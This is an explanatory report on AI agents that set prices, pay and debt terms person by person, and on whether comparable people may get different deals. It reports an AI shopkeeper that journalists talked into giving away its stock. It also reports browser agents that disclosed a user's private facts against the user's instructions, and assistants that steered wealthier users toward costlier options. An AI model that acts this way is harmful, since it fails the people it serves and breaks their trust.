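# How AI agents that set prices and terms person by person should treat comparable people

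## Agents that set terms for one person at a time

A firm's agent is an AI system that quotes, negotiates or chooses terms, with some discretion, on behalf of the firm, which is called its principal. "Terms" means everything the deal fixes, including the price, pay or interest rate, fees, deposits, cancellation and return rights, and how leniently the firm enforces the contract afterwards. Shops, lenders and debt collectors have begun to use such agents to deal with individual people, and an agent that deals with people one at a time can easily give two of them different deals for the same thing. This report covers when an agent may do that and how anyone could tell that it had gone too far.

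*AI is bringing haggling back to holiday shopping* (Schrager, 2026) describes how buyers once haggled in bazaars, then sellers moved to posted prices based on what they thought the average person would pay, and now AI lets them set prices more finely from what they learn about each shopper. Posted prices had the side effect of treating comparable customers alike, if crudely, because a shop assistant who disliked a customer still had to charge the sticker price. Haggling survived for things like cars and furniture, where one sale could pay for a salesperson's time. Software removes most of that cost, which is why people now haggle over dresses too.

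Personalised pricing, which American campaigners and some statutes call "surveillance pricing", means setting a price for one person from data about that person. Dhar and Iwata (2026), in *Yale School of Management: surveillance pricing is just the beginning*, distinguish pricing a taxi ride from pricing the rider. A company is pricing the ride when a trip costs more on a rainy Friday than on a quiet Sunday. If two people on the same corner at the same moment see different fares because of their purchase histories or their phones, it is pricing the rider. Lawmakers, including those in Maryland and Connecticut, have started to act on personalised pricing, and the US Federal Trade Commission has proposed a disclosure policy, as Hong (2026) reported in *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of 'personalized pricing'*.

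### What the agents in use may decide

The clearest example in retail is Nibble, a haggling chatbot from a British startup of the same name. Ian Leslie, marketing chief of the furniture seller Industry West, described his firm's use of it to the trade publication Digital Commerce 360. A "negotiate price" button appears below the purchase button on roughly 70% to 80% of the firm's products. The shopper types an offer, and the bot counters, often with a remark about materials or the warranty. Industry West sets the largest discount the bot may give on each product. If the two sides agree, the shopper gets a personal discount code that expires within 48 hours. About 28% of those who start haggling reach a deal, and 11% of those go on to buy, so about 3% of hagglers make a purchase.

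The bot can choose any discount between zero and the maximum. Leslie said the average agreed discount was below the maximum, which means that many shoppers accepted a smaller discount than the firm was willing to give. A shopper's discount could depend on something quite incidental. One woman told the bot that she already owned four of the firm's bar stools, liked them, and wanted a fifth for less. Nobody had programmed the bot for that situation. It thanked her and gave her a discount within its range, and Leslie was pleased because a good human employee would have done the same. Another owner of four stools who didn't think to mention them might have paid more.

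Retailers also choose who gets to haggle. In the app store of Shopify, a company that hosts online shops, Nibble advertises triggers that open a negotiation when a visitor lingers, returns to a page or is about to leave. It also advertises an option to invite only certain groups, such as "VIPs", by email. Someone outside the invited group may never learn that the price was negotiable.

Reports already describe small price differences between shoppers who haggle with bots. *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes a London software engineer who got a £940 mattress from Eve Sleep for £870. Another user, apparently after the same mattress, posted that he had got the bot down to £862. *The price isn't right*, from Retail Technology Innovation Hub, reports that a shopper at the fashion retailer Oh Polly negotiated a price of £76 for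 a dress already reduced from £175 to £88. The two mattress deals differed by only £8, but neither person would have known about the other's deal without social media.

Firm limits do matter. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) recounts how journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a vehicle. Nibble's ceilings are meant to prevent giveaways like the shopkeeper's. They protect the retailer's margin but don't make the discounts below the ceiling even-handed.

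Commercial vendors rarely publish how their bots choose a price. The best source is *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025), which describes a selling agent built at Alibaba and tested with thousands of sellers on Xianyu, the group's second-hand marketplace. The agent acts for private individuals rather than a firm, but a firm's agent would work the same way. FishBargain has three parts. The first reads the chat and extracts the buyer's latest offer, including offers phrased like "how about 20% off?". The second takes into account what the buyer might do next, then picks an action, such as proposing a price, countering or refusing to go lower. It also picks a way of speaking, such as stressing quality, making market comparisons, creating urgency or appealing to emotion. The third writes the message.

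The system picks its manner of speaking at random on every turn. When it makes a counter-offer, it also draws the price at random, from a bell-shaped distribution cut off at a lower and an upper bound, which depend on the buyer's last offer and the seller's bottom price. Two buyers who typed the same words could therefore get different arguments and different counter-offers, even if the system knew nothing else about either of them. In Kong and colleagues' tests, the full system closed 69% of deals, compared with 55% for a plain language model, with GPT-4o judging from the dialogue whether a sale had occurred.

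In lending, agents can negotiate more than a price. AI has begun to handle parts of how lenders deal with late payments, according to PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026). It arranges payments under the lender's rules and helps borrowers choose a hardship programme, while staff review cases in which a borrower still can't manage the terms. DebtGPT, a research agent from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, goes further by negotiating the terms, including discounts and the size of the upfront payment. In *Everyone is unique*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained it with simulated debtors modelled on 1,000 real conversations between collectors and debtors. They gave each simulated debtor a temperament, a level of financial knowledge and some or no understanding of the legal position.

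DebtGPT's training reward is a weighted sum of two scores. One measures how favourable the final agreement is to the creditor, and the other is a language model's rating of how the conversation went from the debtor's side. Neither score compares one debtor's deal with another's. FishBargain's stated aim is to get the highest possible price for the seller, which doesn't involve comparing buyers' deals either. An agent built this way might still treat people alike, but nothing in its objective rewards it for doing so.

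Individual terms have spread furthest in pay, mostly without any conversation. Uber and Lyft set drivers' compensation by algorithm, and AI Now Institute's *Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages* (2025) argues that there is reason to think the companies use intimate data to find out how little a given driver would accept. According to NELP's *To Make New York More Affordable the Next Mayor Should Ban “Surveillance” Pay and Price Setting*, nurses who take shifts through apps such as Clipboard Health and ShiftKey report individual pay set by reverse auction, in which the lowest bid wins. Both organisations campaign against these practices. The claim about drivers' data is an inference, but there is little doubt that algorithms set the pay.

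### Software that quotes and agents that talk

Unlike Nibble, the pay systems take in data and put out a number. They often don't look like pricing tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* describes wages set by configured rules, thresholds and automatic deductions inside payroll software. Such a system may be unfair, and may be secret, but in principle one can feed it two people's data and compare the results.

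An agent that talks also responds to reasons, chooses arguments and makes concessions over several turns. It can pick up from the dialogue how much a person is prepared to pay. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025), by university researchers and Alibaba staff, some of whom also worked on FishBargain, tests something close to that skill. It scores selling agents on how well they track a buyer's intentions through a long negotiation, across 3,014 tasks. Because no two customers have quite the same conversation, "the same input" becomes hard to define.

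There seems to be no published count of conversational agents as of late 2026, so one has to judge from cases how common they are. Nibble had between 200 and 300 client businesses, according to figures its founders gave reporters, and most of them sold non-essential goods online. In South Africa, the debt-collection company Nutun uses a calling agent named Zoey on more than 80,000 accounts. Its executives said Zoey made 1.8 million calls in a single month (Cline, 2026, *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month*), and Nutun planned to take it abroad in November (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector*). A high call volume does not show that an agent has latitude over terms, however. The best-known corporate users, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, use their negotiating agents with suppliers (MIT Sloan, 2026, *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator*), and suppliers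 are businesses with their own negotiators.

So agents that bargain with individuals in conversation exist but still seem to be a niche, and most work within limits that a human sets, whereas number-only systems already set pay for millions of people. Customers have been quick to use AI too. Schrager cites a September survey in which about 70% of shoppers had used an AI assistant to look for bargains, though most of those assistants probably just searched. A buyer's agent in the fuller sense shops or negotiates for its user. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes one, Grok Bot, which phones businesses and haggles over bills for paying subscribers. Radar Digital's *Chinese store calls for end to repetitive negotiations with Qwen AI* (2026) reports that so many shoppers in China used Alibaba's Qwen to seek discounts that one store asked them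 to stop repeating the request.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose a firm's agent sells a one-year repair contract listed at $100. Ana and Ben ask for it on the same day. The agent offers it to Ana for $85 and to Ben for $98.

A person's willingness to pay is the highest price at which they would still buy. If Ana would pay at most $88 and Ben at most $110, a seller who knew this could charge each of them just under their limit. Economists call this first-degree price discrimination. Second-degree discrimination offers everyone the same menu and lets people sort themselves, as with bulk discounts or airlines that charge extra for a bag. Third-degree discrimination sets a price by group, such as students, pensioners or residents of one country. Economists don't use "discrimination" here as an accusation, and they don't count a price gap that merely matches a gap in costs. A haggling bot can combine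 all three kinds. Nibble advertises invitations for chosen groups, better prices for larger baskets, and a chat that finds the deal each customer needs.

People care a good deal about what others paid, although in economic theory, as Schrager points out, Ben should care only whether the contract is worth $98 to him. To complain, Ben needs a comparator, someone whose terms he can compare with his own. Ana is a real comparator, but one can also be hypothetical, such as Ben himself with the same appliance and the same words but a different sex. The comparison class is the set of people who count as comparable for the decision, and a great deal depends on who decides which people it includes.

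Ben's complaint is more serious if the gap is due to a protected characteristic, a trait such as race or sex for which the law forbids treating someone less favourably. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know the trait, because a postcode, a first name or a turn of phrase can act as a proxy, a neutral-looking fact that carries information about the trait.

The agent can also be held to two different kinds of fairness. Individual fairness requires it to treat similar people similarly. Group fairness requires some average, such as the mean price or the share of people who buy, to be equal across groups. Neither guarantees the other. If the agent quotes $85 to a random half of its female customers and $98 to the other half, and does the same with men, the mean price is $91.50 for both sexes, but people alike in every respect pay prices $13 apart. If it instead quotes $85 to everyone in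 one postcode and $98 to everyone in the next, it treats similar people similarly, provided that postcode counts as a relevant difference. But average prices will differ by race if the two areas differ in racial make-up.

We can't tell from the two quotes alone whether the agent wronged Ben. His contract might differ by allowing free cancellation. If the contracts are the same, Ben may still cost more to serve, perhaps because he owns an older appliance or lives two hours from the nearest technician. If the firm expects to spend $13 more on him, many people would accept that as a permitted ground, which is a fact about the person or the deal that justifies different terms.

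Ana and Ben may also have said different things. Ana may have quoted a rival's price while Ben just asked how much it cost, or Ana may have used a buyer's agent that asked eleven times. People also bargain differently depending on whom they think they face. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) found that people offered more to human opponents than to a GPT-based agent in a laboratory game where players took turns proposing how to split 100 points. If Ben thought the agent was a person, his opening offer may have been too generous.

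One would also want to know what the agent knew before either of them typed anything (past purchases, address, device, an earlier late payment), what it guessed from that, and what the firm had told it to do with such guesses. The gap might also be due to chance. If the agent draws its counter-offers at random, as FishBargain does, Ben might have got $86 by asking again five minutes later. The gap would then not be evidence of how the agent regards people like Ben, though he might reasonably dislike paying $13 more because of a random draw.

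Some of these facts are in the firm's records, some are in the chat, and some can be learned only by rerunning the case. Even with all of them, three questions remain. Which differences between Ana and Ben justify different terms? Which people may Ben compare himself with? If the agent did depart from the rule, how could Ben, a regulator or the firm find out?

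## How an agent arrives at one person's terms

The $13 gap between Ana and Ben could have arisen at almost any point in the agent's decision. The agent starts with instructions and some data, forms a view of the customer, makes an offer, decides whether to concede anything, settles the rest of the contract and leaves a record. A single call to a language model may cover several of these steps, but it helps to take them in order because comparable people can start to be treated differently at each one for a different reason.

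### What the agent is given

A selling agent usually gets a list price, a floor and instructions about when to approach the floor. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests whether agents stay loyal to the person they act for. It includes a briefing from a private seller who wants $15,000 for a 2019 Honda Civic and would accept no less than $12,000. The agent must keep the minimum secret and politely end the conversation if the buyer offers less than $11,500. It may go down to $12,000 only if the buyer is "clearly serious" and has walked away from other options.

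Like the shopper who told Nibble about her bar stools, a buyer who mentions turning down other cars could do better than an equally keen buyer who doesn't, in this case by as much as $3,000. The agent can't check whether the story is true.

Firms may also give their agents facts about the customer. *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) tests how well language models set prices in a simulated car dealership. The selling agent gets a list of the extras a buyer wants on a Mercedes sedan, with their list price and estimated cost to the dealer. It also gets the buyer's age band, income band, household stage, stage of car ownership and main use for the car. It isn't given the buyer's willingness to pay, patience or readiness to walk away. Two buyers who want the same extras and cost the same to serve can look different to this agent because one earns more. A firm could withhold the income band, but the agent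 could still draw on the conversation.

### What it infers about the customer

Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested how much a seller could learn about a buyer's willingness to pay from talking with the buyer's agent. The buyer's agent shopped for wireless headphones, and a selling agent had five models in stock, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had a written description of its customer but no budget figure. The researchers wrote six such profiles to suggest a willingness to pay of $50, $100, $150, $200, $300 or $500. One described a graduate student on a very tight budget, and another described a serious audiophile who had put thousands of dollars into a home listening setup. In the other half, the agent had one of those six amounts as a maximum budget, with strict orders to keep it secret.

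Another model then read each transcript, without the seller's price list or the right answer, and estimated the most the buyer would pay. Alavi and Nozari fitted a line to the estimates. A slope of 1 means a $100 rise in the target raised the estimate by $100 on average, and a slope of 0 means the estimates didn't respond to the target.

| What the buyer's agent had, and what the reader saw | Slope | 95% interval | Average error |
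|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile, full transcript | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.05 | $48 |
| Written profile, identifying phrases stripped from the transcript | 0.93 | 0.89 to 0.97 | $50 |
| Profile without any words about money, full transcript | 0.85 | 0.79 to 0.91 | $58 |
| Secret budget in dollars, full transcript | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.26 | $92 |

With written profiles, the average estimate ranged from $88 for the student to $510 for the audiophile. With secret budgets, it ranged only from $111 to $222, so the reader mostly guessed amounts in the middle.

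Alavi and Nozari call the cause "role coherence". An agent that shops for a student asks what a student would ask. In one transcript, it questioned whether going from $50 to $90 made sense for someone who could charge the headphones between study days. The audiophile's agent asked about driver impedance and codecs and didn't object to a price of $399.99. Both agents behaved like their customers because that was part of being helpful, and neither disobeyed an instruction or revealed a secret.

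The most striking result is that the slope barely changed when a model removed every mention of the buyer's job, education, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the transcripts. The stripped transcripts still contained product preferences and reactions to prices, and one opening line still asked for something "reasonably priced". But a real seller would see those things too, and could hardly serve the customer without them.

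Deleting personal data doesn't stop personalisation. If a firm erased Ben's name, address and purchase history, its agent would still notice that he asked about the premium plan and didn't hesitate at the price, and could infer his willingness to pay from that. His willingness to pay was never stored in a database field, and Alavi and Nozari point out that rules aimed at particular data fields can't cover this kind of inference.

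The experiment has limits. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the reader, and it may be unusually good at reading itself. The customers were invented, and the selling agent never used the estimates to set a price. The estimates could also be quite wrong for individual profiles. An extension with 450 more conversations used three different descriptions for each target. At the $300 target, the average estimate was $290 for an investment analyst, $386 for a music enthusiast and $480 for an audio engineer. If a firm priced on such estimates, three people with the same willingness to pay would get very different quotes because of how their jobs and hobbies came across.

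Secret budgets are also less safe than the 0.21 suggests once the two sides start exchanging offers. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of an agent that offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950 for health insurance. The shrinking steps suggest a limit of about $3,000, which is its actual budget. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, prediction models recovered the hidden budget to within a narrow margin about 82% to 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for always guessing the average. Adding random noise to the offers cut this to between 33% and 40%, though those models had trained only on offers without noise. The simulated buyers all followed a formula that ended exactly at their budget, so real buyers' budgets would probably be harder to predict.

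An agent can reveal private facts about its user just by choosing an option on a website. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), browser agents learned a private fact about their user on one website and then completed a task on another. The user had told them not to disclose personal details, and the second site always offered a general option that revealed nothing. In 61.1% of sessions, the agents still picked an option that revealed the fact, for example by registering for an event through the user's trade union.

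Withholding data did seem to work in one study of buyers' agents. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave personal assistants access to their users' profiles or inboxes and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance and PhD programmes. When users made the same request, eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthier ones. Blocking the financial part of the profile cut the gap in flight prices, which had ranged from $92 to $198, to $17 or less. But blocking employment data widened GPT-5.5's gap in insurance premiums by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month.

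But the 32 invented users in that study combined five traits in every possible way, so a user's wealth had no connection with their job or neighbourhood. Without the financial data, the assistants had nothing else to infer wealth from. Real people's jobs and addresses are related to their wealth, so blocking one category of data would probably achieve less.

Alavi and Nozari propose three defences but tested none of them. An intermediary could turn the customer's description into a generic query before it reaches the seller's agent. The buyer's agent could present a different persona in each session. Or a service could pool many buyers so that no seller could connect a conversation to a person. All three give up some personalisation that the customer might want. Pooling would also do little for Ben during the conversation, since the seller's agent can still raise the price without knowing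 who he is.

### The opening offer

Even a rule that sounds equal can produce unequal prices when the agent's estimates differ between customers. Suppose the firm's agent must leave every customer 20% of the repair contract's estimated value to them. If it estimates $88 for Ana and $110 for Ben, it will charge her $70.40 and him $88. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, writes this price as (1 − η)m, where η is the share left to the buyer and m is the seller's estimate of the value.

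The same rule can also leave one customer with no deal. If Ben's own agent requires the same 20% but estimates that the contract is worth only $100 to him, it will refuse anything above $80. The two agents then fail to trade because they start from different estimates.

In practice, language models may ask for much less than their estimates would allow. Lei ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus through the same 7,500 simulated sales, each with up to five rounds of bargaining. All three closed more than 99% of the sales but bargained poorly for profit. Counting failed sales as zero, they earned an average of $6,749, $4,514 and $5,980 respectively, while a policy that made offers more or less at random earned $6,572. A simple rule that opened at about 2.2 times the list price of the extras and came down steadily to 1.1 times closed only 73% of the sales but earned an average of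 $14,774.

Almost every sale ended with the first offer, including 7,408 of the 7,500 for DeepSeek and all of them for Kimi. This is partly because Lei's simulated buyers accept any price up to their willingness to pay. If the age or income band pushed the first offer up for some buyers, there was almost never any later bargaining to correct it. Lei didn't compare prices across those bands, so we don't know whether this happened. The low profits don't rule it out, because an agent can undercharge everyone and still undercharge some people much more than others.

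Soft pricing may not last if models reason more before they bid. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had 11 models play a merchant against three rival sellers, making a separate bid to each of 24 simulated customers over repeated rounds. Even the strongest model earned less than a third of what it could have made with perfect hindsight. But GPT-5.4 earned $266 with its reasoning effort set to none and $1,936 with it set to high. Lei's three main models ran with reasoning switched off, though a reasoning model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did no better in a short trial.

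The merchants in Ahmed and colleagues' test also kept a written estimate of each customer's tastes and updated it after every bid. Partway through, the researchers changed the tastes of half the customers without announcing it. Some of the models that had learned fastest were among the worst at adjusting. A firm's agent with a memory could likewise quote different prices to two customers who now want the same thing, because its memory of one customer's tastes is out of date.

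### Concessions

After the opening offer, the terms depend more on how the customer behaves. Alavi and Nozari's selling agent could take up to 10% off if the buyer asked for a discount. A buyer who asked might save $25 on the $249.99 headphones, while an otherwise identical buyer who didn't ask would pay full price.

The tone of the other party's messages can also affect the terms an agent reaches. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models against a simulated opponent. They varied how much the opponent's wording revealed about its mood and stance, but the wording never affected its offers. Every model did worse on average when the messages were more expressive, by between 0.9% and 6.3% of the bargaining range, the gap between the lowest price the seller would take and the highest the buyer would pay. Zhang and colleagues attribute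 this to the models conceding too much to warm messages and handling pressure badly.

If so, a friendly customer could pay less than a curt one with the same budget. The difference would usually be small. If the firm would sell the repair contract for $80 and Ben would pay up to $110, 6.3% of that $30 range is about $1.90. The effect also shrank in all 11 models that the researchers retested with price data for real Amazon products.

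The choice of model made a larger difference. Claude Opus 4.6 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro both reached a deal in more than 99% of the cases where one was possible, but they captured about 69% and 52% of the range for their own side. Each model's bargaining style stayed much the same whatever opponent it faced. If the firm switched models between Ana's visit and Ben's, the two of them would in effect have dealt with different salespeople. (Differences in skill between buyers' agents can have a similar effect.)

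### Terms other than price

Two customers can pay the same price and still get different deals. FishBargain, Alibaba's selling agent, leaves some of the other terms to chance too. According to Kong and colleagues, it randomly chooses how to speak to a buyer, and the options include offering something extra, such as a gift or free shipping, and promising good after-sales service. One buyer might get free shipping while another is only warned that the item may soon sell out.

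A firm can also let customers choose their terms from a menu, which can be a way of charging them different prices. Engel (2024) examined this with GPT-4o in *The Negotiation Trap*. In the study, an imaginary firm makes custom video screens at a cost of €20,000 each and has no serious competitor. It can offer everyone the same contract or a choice of three. The "gold" contract guarantees delivery on a fixed date, "silver" lets the firm move the date, and "bronze" lets it cancel the order.

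For each version of the case, Engel asked the model 100 times what the firm should charge and, separately, how many screens it would sell. The starting point was a single contract at about €25,000, with 100 sales and an estimated profit of €815,297, and every menu raised that estimate.

| How the firm offered the menu | Extra profit | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| It fixed its prices before the customer chose | €232,649 | 29% |
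| It set the price after the customer chose | €315,809 | 39% |
| It set the price after the choice, with bronze ticked in advance and the others labelled "upgrades" | €263,724 | 32% |
| It set the price after the choice, with gold ticked in advance and the others labelled "savings" | €127,823 | 16% |

Engel describes two ways a menu sorts customers. The first-order effect is that people differ in how much they will pay for the protection itself, so customers who care about a delivery date pay extra for it and the rest get a discount. The second-order effect is that the choice is evidence of how much the customer would pay for the screen. A customer who insists on a date may be a business with an event to run, and the firm could charge that customer more for the screen as well as the guarantee. A firm that sets its price after seeing the choice can exploit this more fully, which would fit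 the higher profit in the second row of the table.

The experiment doesn't separate the two effects cleanly, and some of the extra profit may have come from other sources. GPT-4o's forecast was for total sales of about 117 screens with a menu, up from 100. Engel had also told it that flexible scheduling cut production costs by 20%, and a customer who picks silver or bronze gives the firm that flexibility.

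The default had a large effect on what the model expected people to buy. With bronze ticked in advance, it expected about 50 bronze sales and 24 gold ones. With gold ticked, it expected 18 bronze and 63 gold. Neither default did better than a menu with no box ticked and the price set afterwards. The default also changed the suggested prices. The same gold contract averaged about €29,700 as an upgrade and €27,300 as the default. A customer who wanted gold could therefore pay about €2,400 more than another who wanted the same contract, because the website had ticked bronze for one and gold for the other.

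Engel also compared the menu with personal data that a firm might get from cookies. Offering the menu and setting the price afterwards raised profit about as much as knowing that a customer lived in a wealthy part of San Francisco, or had taken five intercontinental business-class trips in the past year. The comparison somewhat favors the menu, because Engel held sales at 100 when calculating the value of the personal facts. Still, a firm with no personal data could learn a good deal about its customers by asking which contract they wanted.

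The percentages are weak evidence about real markets. Engel used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, now more than two years old, to generate both the firm's prices and the customers' reactions, with no human customers. But the underlying logic is the ordinary economics of second-degree price discrimination and doesn't depend on GPT-4o's figures.

### What the firm keeps on record

What the firm stored determines whether anyone can later find out where Ana's and Ben's deals diverged. The format used in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) would make a helpful log. On each turn, the selling agent produces a public part, with its offer and message, and a private part, with its reasoning and its estimate of whether the buyer has high or low demand. If a firm kept both parts, an investigator could see that the agent had marked Ben as a high-demand customer before quoting him $98.

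Such notes don't prove why the price changed, because a model's stated belief may have little to do with its next offer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Grok 4.20 judged its opponents most accurately but got only middling deals. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the best possible estimate of its opponent's hidden position closed 1% of the gap between its results and those of an ideal negotiator.

Xie separates several things a record might show: what the firm authorised the agent to do, which kinds of data the agent received, whether the approved rule produced the offer, and which transaction a later complaint or review belongs to. Evidence for one can't replace evidence for another. A firm could prove that Ben's address never reached its agent and still be unable to show that the agent followed the discount rule. And if the agent learned most of what it knew about Ben from talking to him, a log of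 data fields without the transcript would omit most of the information it had about him.

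## Which reasons justify different terms

Even a complete record of how the agent came to quote Ana $85 and Ben $98 wouldn't show whether its reason was good enough. Some writers think the price gap alone gives Ben nothing to complain about. Elegido (2011) concludes in *The Ethics of Price Discrimination* that a fair price doesn't become unjust because someone else paid less. In one of Elegido's cases, a traveller reaches a hotel late on a rainy night, pays $300 for a room, and finds out at breakfast that another guest booked online for $80. Elegido counts $300 as a just price if a substantial portion of guests pay it.

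In *Much Ado About Price Discrimination*, Marcoux (2006) disputes the idea that treating buyers equally means charging them the same price. Suppose everyone pays $20 for a widget. A buyer who would have paid $50 gains $30 in what economists call consumer surplus, while one who would have paid $25 gains only $5. If equal treatment means equal benefit, the seller has to charge these two buyers different prices. If it means applying the same rule to everyone, the seller can still charge them different prices, because the rule could be "charge each person the most they would pay".

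Applying the same rule to everyone is not enough to justify different terms, because a firm could also apply "Charge more to people who sound lonely" to everyone. Any formula treats people alike if they match on the facts it uses, so someone still has to decide which facts it may use.

The philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them, which rules out some reasons for offering different terms. Reinhardt, in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, applies this account to algorithms and stresses that it doesn't matter whether the people affected see the treatment as demeaning. That matters because people seem to be more forgiving of software. In a study described in University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024), insurance prices varied with traits such as age and gender,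 and participants thought the prices fairer when they believed that an algorithm, rather than a sales manager, had set them. On Hellman's account, their tolerance wouldn't make the prices any less wrong.

Most price gaps don't demean anyone. If Ana got $13 off because she asked, that hardly insults Ben. Judging cases like this requires considering the possible reasons one by one.

### Cost, risk and quantity

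Cost is the least controversial reason. If Ben lives two hours from the nearest technician and pays the same price as Ana, she covers part of the cost of his visits. Most people accept cost as a reason to charge more, according to *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986), a telephone survey of Toronto and Vancouver residents about imaginary shops, landlords and employers. When a grocer's wholesale cost for lettuce rose by 30 cents a head, 79% found it acceptable to add 30 cents to the price. When a landlord's costs rose, 75% accepted a rent increase to cover them, even though the tenant lived on a fixed income and would have to move.

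Kahneman and colleagues explain these answers with a principle they call "dual entitlement". Under this principle, customers are entitled to the terms of a reference transaction, such as the price they paid last time or the going rate, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. The firm may raise prices to protect that profit, but not to increase it by arbitrarily taking away the customer's usual terms. The firm may also keep the savings when its costs fall. When the cost of making a table fell by $20, 53% of respondents thought it acceptable for the factory to keep its price the same.

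The paper presents all this as a description of public opinion and claims no moral authority for it. It also notes that people tend to get used to whatever is normal. If personal prices became common enough, people might stop objecting to them, but that wouldn't show that their earlier objections were mistaken.

The main argument against charging by cost is that people often can't help what they cost. A deaf customer who needs an interpreter on the phone costs more to serve, and many people would say the firm should spread that expense across all its customers. Firms can also use the word "cost" loosely. In the same surveys, 79% thought it unfair for a grocer to raise the price of peanut butter already on the shelf because the next delivery would cost more. A higher quote for Ben should reflect what the firm expects to spend on him.

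Risk can justify different terms, even though the expected cost may never arise, if the firm has decent evidence that a borrower resembles the people who defaulted. If a lender charged everyone the same rate, safe borrowers would pay for other people's defaults, or the lender would turn risky applicants away. But a borrower with a high risk score pays more because of what similar people did, before doing anything wrong themselves, and the higher rate makes the loan harder to repay.

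Quantity discounts are easy to defend because anyone can see the condition and meet it by buying more. Steinberg (2019), in *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, counts this openness in their favour. The discounts still work better for people who have the money and space to stock up.

A firm that offers everyone the same menu of contracts can still make the cheap option worse than it needs to be. Steinberg quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit on nineteenth-century railways whose third-class carriages had no roofs. Roofs would have cost little, but they would have tempted passengers who could afford second class to travel in third, so the railways let poorer passengers get wet. A selling agent could likewise worsen the cancellation rights or delivery dates on its cheap option.

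### Willingness to pay

Some products might not exist if firms couldn't charge by willingness to pay. *Progressive Pricing* (Coker and Izaret, 2020) gives the example of a software firm with $100,000 in start-up costs and a cost of $1 per copy. It could sell 2,500 copies at $30, 5,000 at $10, 10,000 at $5 or 20,000 at $1. The best single price is $30, which leaves $72,500 after the cost of the copies, so the firm would lose money. If it could charge each customer the highest of those four prices that they would accept, it would have $115,000 left and make a profit of $15,000. Elegido makes the same argument about products in general that need a large investment up front. The argument doesn't support a firm that was already profitable at a single price.

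In Steinberg's example, a gallon of milk sells for $5. Bill would pay up to $20 and Alex up to $4, so Bill buys the milk and Alex goes without. If the seller charges each of them their limit, both get milk and revenue rises from $5 to $24. But only $4 of the extra $19 comes from the sale to Alex, and the other $15 comes from charging Bill more. Alex now has milk but has paid as much as it was worth to her, so she is hardly better off.

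Steinberg accepts that personalized prices could make people's welfare and resources more equal, but objects to how the seller treats its customers. Steinberg imagines a shop writing to Bill to say that it has calculated that the most he would pay for a bundle of DVDs is $40 and set his price there, and that Alex will pay $16. An explanation would help if Bill had merely missed a sale, but this one makes things worse because he learns that the shop assessed him and took as much as it could.

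Steinberg also argues that customers benefit from markets mainly because sellers have to compete for them. If every seller knows the most a customer will pay and charges it, the customer gains nothing by shopping around. Marcoux thinks competition would prevent this. If Amazon charged each customer the most they would pay, Barnes & Noble could charge less, and the two would keep undercutting each other until prices reached cost. Steinberg replies that firms can only price this way if they already have market power, so we can't assume that a rival will undercut them.

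Benjamin Shiller, an economist at Brandeis University, is closer to Marcoux on this point. In an interview in *Buyer beware* (Cardillo 2025), he said that when several firms compete, personal prices can intensify the competition and leave customers better off. By contrast, Moriarty (2021) argues in *Why online personalized pricing is unfair* that an online retailer that personalises prices competes unfairly.

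The strength of Steinberg's objection therefore depends largely on whether the customer can go elsewhere, as someone buying headphones usually can. The objection applies almost fully to an agent like DebtGPT, because a debtor can't take the debt to a rival collector.

### Who gained at ZipRecruiter

The best evidence on who gains from personal prices comes from ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. In August and September 2015, Dubé and Misra had the site quote each of 7,867 new small-business customers one of ten prices at random, an experiment they report in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022). The usual price was $99, and the test prices ran from $19 to $399. Customers had already entered details such as their location, the type of job and the benefits they offered. Dubé and Misra used those details and the customers' decisions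 to estimate how price affected each customer's chance of buying. They then calculated the most profitable single price and the most profitable price for each customer.

| Pricing | Monthly price | Revenue per potential customer | Consumer surplus per potential customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personal prices | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personal prices with a cap | $126 to $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

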